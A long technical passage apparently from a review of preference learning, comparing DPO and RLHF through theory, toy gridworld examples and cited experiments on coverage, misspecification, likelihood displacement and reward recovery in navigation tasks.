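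Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own answers during training can also help greatly, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a simplified model in which the policy's log probabilities are linear in known features. In the worst case, any learner that only gets comparisons of the starting policy's answers needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, where C measures how badly those answers cover the target. If the learner can instead sample from its updated policy and get new labels after each round, C is multiplied only by log(1/ε), and the 1/ε² term that remains doesn't depend on C. This is because the first round moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the second round's comparisons more informative.

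### What does sampling add without new labels?

The faster learning that Kim and colleagues describe requires a judge to label the new behaviour. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores the new answers instead, and its only information about the judges comes from the original comparisons.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. This holds however few comparisons there are and however poorly they cover the possible answers. The proof assumes that the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same set of rewards, and that training finds the exact optimum. With a reference policy, it also requires that the network can represent the best policy.

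Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO both with and without new samples to rule out a difference between algorithms. To add new samples, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. The reward model started from the same network as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher with new samples than without, and the gap stayed about the same as they varied the amount of data.

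Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts the policy summarised made almost no difference, so extra samples don't seem to help merely by making the optimisation easier. Both versions penalised departures from a reference policy in the same way, so the weakness Song and colleagues found in DPO's penalty can't explain the whole gap.

A third result is that a separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than one that had to be a sum of the policy's log probabilities. DPO's implicit reward, which measures those log probabilities against a reference policy, was the least accurate of the three, even on comparisons of the kind it had trained on.

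Their preferred explanation is a *generation–verification gap*. For many tasks it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one, so the reward is a simpler function than the best policy. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will learn a fairly simple reward, and RLHF then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't best for any simple reward.

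If this explanation is right, new samples won't help when recognising a good answer is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, new samples raised the win rate by about 1 point. In the other case, the true reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording matches that of a summary written by a person. A reward model would need the person's summary to calculate this score, and a model with that summary could copy it. New samples gave no improvement there, but another round of ordinary DPO training gave a small one, so the policy still had room to improve.

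These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but they don't settle whether it is right. The two-word task used comparisons from GPT-4o instead of people, and nobody measured how complex the rewards and policies were. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

### Is a good route easier to recognise than to find?

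Navigation seems a natural place for such a gap, and Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A reward model only has to learn that routes that reach the goal without passing through a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to specify which way to go in every cell. If a ten-by-ten grid contains mud and a goal in known places, two numbers describe the reward, but a policy with four possible moves has three free probabilities in each of the 100 cells. The small map has no such gap because its policy has only two free probabilities, one at the start and one at the junction.

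Even a simple reward can't be learned without the right comparisons. Suppose the reward model is given which routes touch the mud and which reach the goal, and only has to learn the reward for each. If the comparisons leave out routes into the pit, it correctly learns that the mud lowers the reward by 1. But every remaining route reaches the goal, so it can't learn the goal's reward. If it sets that reward to 0, it scores the pit as highly as the detour to the goal, and RLHF enters the pit 37% of the time. Comparisons with any route that misses the goal would correct this, even if that route ended somewhere other than the pit. A policy with a separate probability in each place would need comparisons that involve the junction.

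A walker also learns more from sampling than a language model does. In both cases, as Swamy and colleagues point out, the reward model's labels add no information about the judges' preferences. But a walker who tries an unfamiliar path also finds out where it leads, which counts as interaction. Without interaction, a walker with a good reward model can plan only along recorded paths or on a supplied map.

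### When fixed data are enough

None of these results shows that DPO has to sample. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient, and Swamy and colleagues' explanation implies that RLHF loses its advantage with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the right action everywhere. On the map, adding comparisons between the mud and the pit is enough. With enough Bradley–Terry labels on those and on the original pair, the DPO loss has only one minimum, the best policy, which enters the pit 7% of the time.

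Good coverage is fairly easy to get in a gridworld. A five-by-five grid with four moves per cell has 100 combinations of cell and move. If the data included each combination equally often at every step, C_sa would be at most 100, even though there are about a million sequences of ten moves. Random walks from one corner would be far less even because they seldom reach the opposite corner, so the researcher has to choose starting points and routes deliberately. Even perfect coverage of the cells can't separate two features that always occur together.

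Kim and colleagues' lower bound applies to comparisons of the starting policy's own answers, but a researcher can choose better answers to compare. Kim and colleagues describe how to calculate which ones before training. When this fixed design supplies half of the data in each of two rounds, the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the target. The other half still comes from the current policy, so the method isn't fully offline.

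Where good coverage is impossible, a learner can be *pessimistic*, treating behaviour that is rare in the data as bad. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic learner with a reward model needs data to cover only the best policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds pessimism into a method similar to DPO by changing the penalty to the chi-squared divergence. It also proves that covering a single policy isn't enough for such guarantees when judges can have arbitrary preferences.

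Pessimism about unrecorded areas would keep the walker out of pits, but also away from shortcuts. To avoid pits and still try new routes, the walker must be trained on recordings of failures. In a gridworld, a program can collect these by harmlessly walking into every pit, but with a real robot, somebody has to let it fall or find recordings of earlier accidents.

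## What if the policy cannot express the reward, or training stops short of it?

Even with unlimited comparisons of every route, training recovers the returns only if the policy can represent the matching probabilities. On the map with β = 1, the best policy takes the detour with probability 0.607 and then the goal with probability 0.881. A table with a separate entry for each choice can represent both probabilities, unlike a policy that has to turn left equally often in both places.

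*Realizability* is the assumption that the model being trained can represent the true answer exactly. DPO needs this assumption because its formula for the return describes the best of all possible policies. If a network can produce only some policies, the best of these generally doesn't satisfy the formula, and its implicit rewards differ from the returns by more than a constant. Statisticians call such a model *misspecified*.

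### Three routes and one parameter

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 0. These happen to be the returns of the mud, the detour to the goal and the pit, so the three routes can stand in for the options. The reference policy here takes each route a third of the time, for an average return of 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ:

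$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}}\,\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

Raising θ makes the mud more likely and the detour to the goal less likely. With β = 1, the implicit rewards of the mud, the detour and the pit are θ, −θ and 0, plus a shared constant. The true returns don't fit this pattern because both goal routes are better than the pit, and the policy can rank one of them above the pit only by ranking the other below it.

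To see this geometrically, plot each reward as a point whose two coordinates are how far the mud and the detour to the goal lie above the pit. The true reward is the point (1, 2), and the policies form the line (θ, −θ), with the reference policy at the origin. DPO projects the true reward onto that line. Its measure of distance adds up, over all pairs, the divergence between the judges' true choice probabilities and the ones the policy implies, weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. Every pair therefore pulls θ towards the value that would fit that pair perfectly:

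| Pair | True difference | Policy's difference | θ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour to goal minus mud | 1 | −2θ | −0.5 |
| Mud minus pit | 1 | θ | 1 |
| Detour to goal minus pit | 2 | −θ | −2 |

With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO converges to θ = −0.43 and the average return rises to 1.17. With 50 comparisons of the mud and the pit and five of each of the other two pairs, it converges to θ = 0.40. The policy then takes the mud 47% of the time, the pit 32% and the best route 21%. Its implicit rewards also rank the best route last, and its average return is 0.895, lower than before training.

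More data wouldn't help, because these results already use the exact Bradley–Terry probabilities. Multiplying all the counts by a million gives the same θ. With five comparisons of each of the other pairs, 19 comparisons of the mud and the pit are enough to bring the average return below 1. Poor coverage doesn't explain these results either, since the reference policy takes every route and the judges compare every pair.

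A reward model with a separate score for each route would learn the correct returns regardless of the counts. RLHF would then find the best policy that the single parameter allows. At β = 1, that policy has θ close to −1.00 and an average return of 1.42.

### Adding the missing freedom

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response during training. The offsets may only change the reward in ways that would not affect RLHF's choice of θ near the reference policy. When θ is 0, a small change in θ moves probability between the two goal routes without changing the pit's probability. Adding the same amount to the rewards of both goal routes therefore does not affect RLHF's choice.

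The example lacks this freedom. Setting θ to −0.5 gives rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding an offset of 1.5 to both goal routes changes them to 1, 2 and 0. All three pairs now fit perfectly, so their counts no longer matter. The policy's average return is 1.20.

That is still well below RLHF's 1.42. AuxDPO provably finds RLHF's policy when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. Further from the reference, lowering θ also reduces the pit's probability, and AuxDPO's approximation leaves out this benefit.

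For language models, AuxDPO learns two offsets per pair and enforces the restriction on them only approximately. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve of their main comparisons. Before training on general preference data, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. After training, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

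AuxDPO also did much better when only a small part of the network was trainable, as the theory predicts. But it often did better when every parameter was trainable as well. Its separate offsets for each response might help just by letting training discount odd labels, so these gains don't establish that misspecification was the problem.

### Which limit hurts which method?

A reward model can be too limited as well. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation:

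| What cannot represent the truth | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither model | RLHF and DPO find the same best policy |
| Only the policy | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO may not |
| Only the reward model | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may not |
| Both | A tie if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

One of their constructions uses a policy equivalent to the one-parameter policy above. Suppose both goal routes return 1, the pit returns 0, and β is 0.1. Comparisons between the mud route and the pit push θ up, and comparisons between the detour and the pit push it down equally hard. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy, which enters the pit a third of the time and scores 0.667 on the RLHF objective. RLHF with the correct reward scores 0.890, because it can move θ far in either direction and still reach the goal.

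If the reward model has this limit but the policy can take on any probabilities, the reward model fits the comparisons best by scoring all three routes equally. RLHF therefore stays at the reference policy and scores 0.667, while DPO finds the best policy and scores 0.959.

When both models are limited, a reward that fits the comparisons less well can produce a better policy. In another construction with the same returns, RLHF can learn only one reward: 0.1 for one goal route, −0.1 for the other and 0 for the pit. This fits the comparisons worse than DPO's equal rewards, but RLHF scores 0.729 and DPO 0.667. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) raises the same concern about its own method, whose guarantees hold only under exact realizability. Without it, training may favour a reward that fits the preferences well but gives a worse policy.

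Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't necessarily help a policy that cannot express the reward. In a version of the example with returns of 12, 12 and 0, DPO reached the same poor policy with and without new comparisons, even with a sampling method designed for the purpose.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they instead froze most of the reward model. These results support the predicted order, but they don't test DPO on a fixed dataset, because it received new comparisons throughout training. Also, RLHF's "strong" reward model was the true reward itself.

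### The cost of learning what comes next

Realizable problems can also be harder for DPO when data are limited, because the policy has to learn soft values as well as rewards. For example, stepping onto the detour scored +0.194 although its reward was 0. Shi, Zhou and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers where this makes a large difference. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, but the value of what follows depends on many more.

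When only k of d features matter and there are n comparisons, a reward model that favours solutions with few features has a squared error of at most about √(k log d / n) in its reward differences. DPO's error is at least about d/n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter and there are 5,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.08 and 0.2, ignoring constants. DPO's bound shrinks faster as data accumulate, so beyond about 29,000 comparisons in this example, the theorem no longer shows an advantage for the reward model.

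In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. Both started from the same network, so a difference in size can't explain this.

### When training stops early

A policy may be able to represent the reward but not reach it because training stops too early. On the map with β = 1, the detour to the goal becomes more likely than the mud only when its implicit reward is more than 0.693 higher. By the end of training, the difference is 1. If training stops when the difference is 0.5, the implicit rewards rank the two routes correctly, but the walker is still more likely to take the mud.

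Trained language models often keep such wrong rankings. When Chen and colleagues tested several common datasets in 2024, most models had a ranking accuracy below 60%. Those models, such as Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, are now old, but the explanation is more general. If the reference policy makes the rejected answer e^c times as likely as the preferred one, training corrects the ranking only when the loss on that pair falls to

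$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.598 when c is 2, but to 0.007 when c is 50. A c of 50 is not unusual for long answers. Training can lower the average loss considerably without reaching the required loss on the difficult pairs.

Chen and colleagues may have overstated how well perfect training would do, because they treated a preference as almost certain whenever all the raters agreed. A few raters can agree by chance.

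Training until the rankings are right isn't always good. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's) rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted mostly to variants such as "yes", which does little harm. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much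 more likely.

The cause is how a network represents words. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a word's score is the dot product of that list and the word's own list. Suppose, for illustration, that "No" is (1, 0.5), "Never" is (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" is (−1, 0.5). Training on "No" over "Never" moves the prompt's list in the direction of their difference, (−0.2, 1). A step of that size raises the score of "No" by 0.3 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.74, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.7. The score of "Yes" rises most because the subtraction almost cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

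For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the network's internal representations of the two answers. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups whose paired answers were more similar by this measure. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the size of the fall.

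Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of both shifted probability to answers that complied. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall.

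However, displacement can be correct, depending on where the probability goes. On the map, the mud is usually preferred to the pit, but the best policy still lowers the mud's probability from 0.5 to 0.393 because the detour to the goal is better.

Later work confirms the problem and offers partial remedies. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the answer that was most likely before training, which was not among the preferred ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also describes probability concentrating on outputs that were already likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue.

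Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also corresponds to a different problem, which penalizes departures from the reference only on the compared answers. Every solution to that problem lowers a compared answer's probability to at most 37% of its reference value if some uncompared answer has at least as high a reward. Their alternative, SquaredPO, in effect raises β for an answer as its probability falls.

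When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, the DPO model won only 34.7% of comparisons with the untrained model after four passes through the data, while the SquaredPO model won 51.0%. SquaredPO prevented the damage but produced hardly any improvement, and the preferred answers still lost some probability. With SquaredPO, the implicit reward read from the policy is also different. It is β(log t)/t instead of β log t, where t is the ratio of the trained to the reference probability.

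### What a table avoids

A gridworld policy can be a table with separate action probabilities for each cell. If moves are deterministic and the reward depends only on the cell and the move, such a table can usually represent the best policy, so the one-parameter failure doesn't arise. On the map, each pair of return gaps corresponds to exactly one table, and the loss has no false minimum where training could get stuck.

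A table may be unable to express the reward when episodes have a time limit. If episodes end after ten steps, a walker far from the goal with two steps left has no reason to head towards it, while a walker in the same cell with nine steps left does. To represent both cases, the table needs the number of remaining steps as part of the state. Even then, it can't represent chance outcomes, as in the slippery junction example.

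Tables also avoid the kind of displacement that comes from similar representations. Jian and colleagues show that a small training step on one pair raises the preferred answer's probability if this quantity is positive:

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

Here g_w and g_l are the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers with respect to the parameters. For a table with one entry per route, the quantity equals 1 − π(w) + π(l), which is positive as long as every route has nonzero probability.

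Even with one entry per action, displacement can still occur if a walker doubles back. Suppose the junction also has a path back to the start, and the reference policy chooses equally among its three options. The preferred walk takes the detour and then the goal. The rejected walk takes the detour, returns to the start, takes the detour again and reaches the goal. The rejected walk includes the detour twice and the preferred walk includes it once, so DPO lowers the detour's probability. The quantity above is −1/6, and the preferred walk becomes less likely. If this were the only pair, further training would drive the detour's probability towards zero. Random walks often double back, so a navigation dataset could contain many such pairs. Comparisons with the mud route would counteract the effect.

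A neural policy has all of these problems and some of its own. A large enough network can represent any table for a 25-cell grid, so realizability need not fail there. But the cells share parameters, so a training step that discourages a move in one cell can also discourage it in others that look similar. In a larger environment, where the network can't represent every combination of choices, the learned policy also depends on how often judges compared each pair.

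## How is recovery tested in small navigation tasks, and what was found?

DPO is most likely to recover a reward in gridworlds, because a table of action probabilities can usually represent the best policy and a few thousand well-chosen walks can cover every move on a small map. If DPO failed there with Bradley–Terry judges and deterministic moves, there would be an error in either the theory or the code.

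The answer is also easy to check in a gridworld. The researcher wrote the reward, so they know its true value at every step. Dynamic programming gives the soft values and the best policy exactly, so the researcher can compare a trained policy with the best one cell by cell. Closing a path or moving the goal takes one line of code. Nobody can make these comparisons for a chatbot, because the reward behind people's opinions of its answers can't be written down.

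Published experiments have used only some of these advantages. None of the studies below reports training a policy with DPO on a fixed set of whole-route comparisons and then checking its implicit rewards against the hidden ones, but they test parts of this procedure.

### Making the comparisons

First, the rewards have to be small enough that judges sometimes make mistakes. If the goal gives +50 and the pit gives −50, a Bradley–Terry judge will practically never prefer the pit, so its comparisons show that the goal is better but not by how much.

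Next, the researcher needs pairs of recorded walks. Both walks in a pair must start in the same place and run to the end. Some walks must end badly, and any that double back need enough others to counteract them. It also helps to record which policy produced each walk. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that when moves involve chance, a bad outcome may come from a bad policy or from bad luck, and it proposes including the policy's identity in the training data.

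A program then adds up each walk's hidden rewards and draws the label at random with its Bradley–Terry probability. If hundreds of simulated judges vote, it is better to keep their votes as separate labels, because taking the majority removes the mistakes needed for learning.

The learner has access to the cells, the moves and the labels. It must not have access to the rewards, even indirectly, so the researcher should choose β, the learning rate and the stopping point using held-out comparisons rather than by running policies on the map.

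### What to measure, and against what

Each of the four senses of recovery needs its own measure. To test ranking, the researcher can compare the policy's predicted preference probabilities with the true ones on pairs of routes that were not in the data. Counting how often the policy agrees with the judge's labels is cruder, since even a perfect learner would agree with only 78% of labels spread evenly over the three pairs on the map. The measure for behaviour is the average return, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. The measure for the reward function itself is a distance such as STARC, which is unaffected by shaping. To test the last sense, the researcher changes the map and measures the return again.

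These numbers are useful mainly in comparison with one another. Comparing the trained policy with the untrained one shows how much training added, and comparing it with a policy that only imitates the winning walks shows whether the losing walks contributed anything. A reward model with a planner shows whether the comparisons contained enough information, and a planner with the true reward shows the best that any learner could have done.

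The three-route map shows how these controls can differ. Suppose β is 1 and the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels. The two middle columns give differences in implicit reward, both of which should be 1. In the last column, a rockfall has closed the path from the junction to the goal.

| Policy | Average return | Detour to goal minus mud | Mud minus pit | Return after the rockfall |
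|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reference | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Imitation of winners | 1.408 | 1.171 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| DPO | 1.462 | 1 | 1 | 0.393 |
| Planner with fitted or true reward | 1.462 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |

Imitation earns nearly as much return as DPO and ranks the three routes correctly, so a researcher who measured only returns and rankings could easily conclude that it had recovered the reward. But it gets the size of the gaps between routes wrong. Its implicit rewards imply that a judge would prefer the mud to the pit 56% of the time, while the true figure is 73%.

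After the rockfall, both trained policies do worse than the untrained one, because training made them more likely to take the detour. The planner works out a new route. (It keeps the same penalty for leaving the reference policy, so that the comparison with DPO is fair.)

A planner that uses DPO's step scores as rewards also earns 0.731 on the new map, so DPO's poor result in the last column doesn't mean that the reward is lost. A good test therefore runs the old policy on the changed map and also plans afresh with its scores.

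### What a pretrained model can do already

The untrained control is especially important when the policy is a language model. In *Foundation Models as World Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) described a square grid to several language models in words. The agent started in the bottom-left corner, and the reward was in the top-right. On a five-by-five grid, they had each model predict the result of all 100 combinations of cell and move. The largest models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, handled all the rules correctly when the prompt stated them in full. With a shorter prompt they made some mistakes near the edges, and smaller models made more.

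Sasso and colleagues also let the models choose the moves. The better ones had excellent policies for the simple grid without any training on the task, because the prompt told them where the reward was and they only had to go there. If one of these models had been trained on preferences and then reached the goal, that result would have shown nothing about preference training.

Even a model that ignored the goal could do well on this grid. Choosing "up" or "right" with equal probability at every step leads from the bottom-left to the top-right corner in about 10 moves on average, counting moves into a wall, which have no effect. The shortest route takes 8. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and found a general tendency to go up and right.

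The three maps were 19 by 21 cells, with walls and dead ends, and the model saw only the cells within two steps of places it had been, plus the area around the goal. The habit was harmful on these maps and could make a model walk in loops. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning still reached the goal reliably on all of them, though not by the shortest path. Other models were inconsistent.

Adding five worked examples to the prompt helped the reasoning models make fewer invalid moves and take shorter paths. The examples showed a move in each direction and a collision with a wall, but contained no preferences. A model fine-tuned on comparisons also sees many valid moves, so some of its improvement may come from seeing those moves, and the imitation control would show how much.

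Words are another source of prior knowledge, since a language model can avoid something called a pit without learning from comparisons. The researcher can replace "mud", "pit" and "goal" with meaningless symbols, or reverse the hidden reward in half of the runs so that judges prefer the pit. In the reversed runs, a policy that learns from the comparisons should go to the pit.

Pretraining also complicates the rule against interaction. Sasso and colleagues had language models simulate the grid and trained separate reinforcement learning agents on the simulated moves before they entered the real one. This counts as interaction, though only with a simulator. A language model fine-tuned with DPO receives no such simulated experience, but if it can already predict moves, it may find a way round a rockfall by reasoning. Its success on the changed map would then depend partly on what it learned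 in pretraining.

### People comparing delivery routes

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* collected preferences from people in a ten-by-ten gridworld with a known reward. A delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It loses 1 or 2 on each ordinary step, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers recruited people online, explained the rewards to them as dollar amounts and let them drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who seemed to have misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

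They first tested whether a return model or a regret model of the judge better fits these choices. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the return model about 54%. The regret model fits the choices better, but neither predicts them well. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position than it started.

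Next they fitted a reward to the comparisons under each model and planned with it on the map. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced a policy that scored above 0.9 on the scale from random to best. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often. So fairly few noisy human comparisons were enough for good behaviour, even though the models explained individual choices badly.

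The return model, however, needed a correction and extra data. All the compared clips had the same length, so the fitting process could add a constant to every step's reward and make endless driving the best plan, as with the planner that circled at the junction. Without a correction for this, the return model did catastrophically badly. The researchers also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the model's results, because without it the model's policies were worse than random.

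A similar test used simulated judges on 100 randomly generated maps. Each clip showed three random moves from a random starting cell, and each model learned from judges who behaved exactly as it assumed. The regret model reached the 0.9 mark on more maps at every dataset size, whether or not the judges made mistakes. Since the return model did worse even with judges who judged by return, its mismatch with how people judge isn't its only disadvantage.

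The study involved no trial and error, but the planner had the complete map, which makes the study a good example of the fitted-reward control. It includes a random policy and the true optimum for comparison, but neither a policy that imitates the preferred clips nor one trained directly on the comparisons, so it can't show whether DPO would have done as well with the same data.

### Finding a hidden goal in a dark room

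*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) has the closest thing to a gridworld test of DPO without interaction. Its environment, DarkRoom, is a ten-by-ten grid with one goal cell. At each of 100 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal.

The goal differs from task to task, with 80 goals for training and 20 others for testing. All the tasks share one policy, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) with no pretraining on text. Its input is the agent's current cell and a set of labelled comparisons from the current task. For a new goal, it gets comparisons for that goal as input while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning.

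Dong and colleagues generated the data with a program that proposed two moves at each step. One was random, and the other came from a policy that mixed random moves with optimal ones. A simulated judge picked between them, and the agent made the chosen move. They recorded 1,000 walks for each goal, about 8 million comparisons in total. They then trained the transformer with a version of the DPO loss for single moves, in which the reference policy chooses at random. They call the method In-Context Preference Optimization (ICPO).

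On the unseen goals, ICPO almost always did better than the policies that had produced its input comparisons. It did about as well as a transformer that received the same kind of input but was trained on optimal moves. A third transformer, trained on optimal moves and given the true rewards as input, did best overall, but ICPO matched it when ICPO's input came from a good policy.

The agent trained only on fixed data and couldn't explore before the test. The experiment is convincing evidence that preferences alone can produce good behaviour without interaction. It is much weaker evidence that a policy can work out a reward from comparisons of routes, because the judge had already done the hardest part.

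The judge chose between moves by their optimal advantage. A step towards the goal leads to two more steps of reward than a step away from it, and one more than staying put. The judge therefore picks it over a step away 88% of the time and over staying put 73% of the time, whether the goal is one cell away or fifteen. These labels give the learner a noisy hint about the best move in each cell, so it never has to connect a move with a reward that comes much later.

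(The paper also has a description of DarkRoom in which the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. That can't be how the labels came about. An optimal planner would nearly always arrive in time whatever the first move was, so almost all advantages would be equal and the labels would be coin tosses. In an example elsewhere in the paper, two walks spend 68 and 71 steps at the goal.)

The experiments lack a control that only imitates the preferred moves. This matters because the loss, like CPL's, scales down the log probability of the rejected move by a factor λ. With λ = 1, this is ordinary DPO. As λ approaches 0, the rejected move disappears from the loss, leaving a form of imitation. Lowering λ improved the results in DarkRoom, so it is quite possible that imitating the preferred moves would have worked just as well, and that the comparisons mattered mainly for picking out good moves.

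A λ below 1 also distorts the implicit rewards. When the true values of two actions differ by 1 and β = 1, ordinary DPO learns a difference of 1, but with λ = 0.5 the learned difference is 1.10. Dong and colleagues measured the return. They didn't compare implicit rewards with true ones, and they say that their loss functions don't assume the true reward can be recovered. New goals also change the reward but not the room, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learned reward still holds on a different map.

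They did study comparisons of whole walks, with 5,000 pairs for each goal and labels based on total return. But they gave up on training the policy directly on these comparisons, which they considered less straightforward. Instead, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons, used it to label every step, and trained a policy on the labelled data. That is a sensible choice, but it leaves out direct training on whole walks where every move has only one possible result, the case that the DPO derivation covers best.

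In a side experiment, Dong and colleagues tested whether language models could label the walks. They told the models where the goal was and asked which of two walks was better. Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly because they couldn't count the visits to the goal. GPT-4.1, which could run a short program to count them, labeled all 100 pairs correctly, though even correct labels show only which walk was better, not by how much.

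### Language models on a tokenized grid

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, applies DPO to language models that navigate a gridworld written as text tokens. It compares DPO with contrastive preference optimization, a related method that also learns from pairs, and with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts from the current policy and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO needs new attempts throughout training, so it requires interaction with the environment. DPO can train without interaction, but the abstract doesn't specify how the pairs were collected.

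According to the abstract, the two methods that learn from pairs can make the policy worse when they lack "valid negatives", meaning suitable examples of rejected behaviour. The abstract doesn't explain what makes a negative valid, but a bad one could do harm if, for example, someone built a dataset by marking an expert's walk as preferred and any other walk as rejected. Some of the rejected walks would be just as good as the expert's, and DPO would still make their moves less likely.

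The abstract also reports that these methods have trouble recovering several different modes of behaviour from a pretrained starting point. For DPO, the theory predicts something like this even when training works perfectly. If two routes both return 2 and the reference policy takes the first one 90% of the time, judges will choose each route equally often. The correct difference in implicit reward is then zero, so the trained policy keeps the nine-to-one ratio, however much data it is trained on. This may or may not be what happened in the experiments, but a lack of variety isn't evidence against reward recovery.

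Adding imitation of demonstrations to GRPO made it more robust in some of the tasks. These findings are all about how stable the behaviour is. The abstract gives no figures and mentions neither a comparison of implicit and true rewards nor a fitted reward with a planner.

### Learning while acting

Good results are easier to get but harder to interpret when a policy can act during training. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-by-five grid in which about half of the cells hold a random reward, positive or negative. The agent starts in the middle and makes 20 moves. Each move has a 0.4 probability of going in the opposite direction to the one the agent chose, so agents that make the same choices often end up in different places. This is the same kind of randomness as at the slippery junction, but it affects every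 move, and DPO's formula can't account for it.

Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA) uses a loss much like DPO's, but with no reference policy and with α in place of β. The policy, stored as a table, keeps producing new pairs of walks, and simulated judges label them by total reward. DFA learned faster than two-stage systems that fitted a reward model and then trained a policy on it, and it came close to an agent trained on the true reward. It also did at least as well as an online version of DPO.

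These controls are better than those in most of these studies because they include both a fitted reward and the true reward, though the agents learned by trial and error instead of planning. But the comparison with reward models may be uneven. According to the listed settings, DFA trained on 100,000 pairs of walks, while the two reward models trained on about 5,000 and 10,000. The settings also list 1,000 rounds of policy training for the fitted reward and 100,000 for the true one, although the paper states that all methods had the same amount of contact with the environment.

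In the main experiment, each label was the majority vote of 500 simulated judges. When two walks differ by 0.5 in total reward, one judge picks the better walk 62% of the time, but the majority of 500 is almost never wrong. DFA therefore learned mostly from how the walks ranked. Labeling 100,000 pairs this way takes 50 million votes, too many to collect from people in practice. The researchers report the same pattern of results with fewer judges and on larger grids, including a 20-by-20 grid with one judge per pair.

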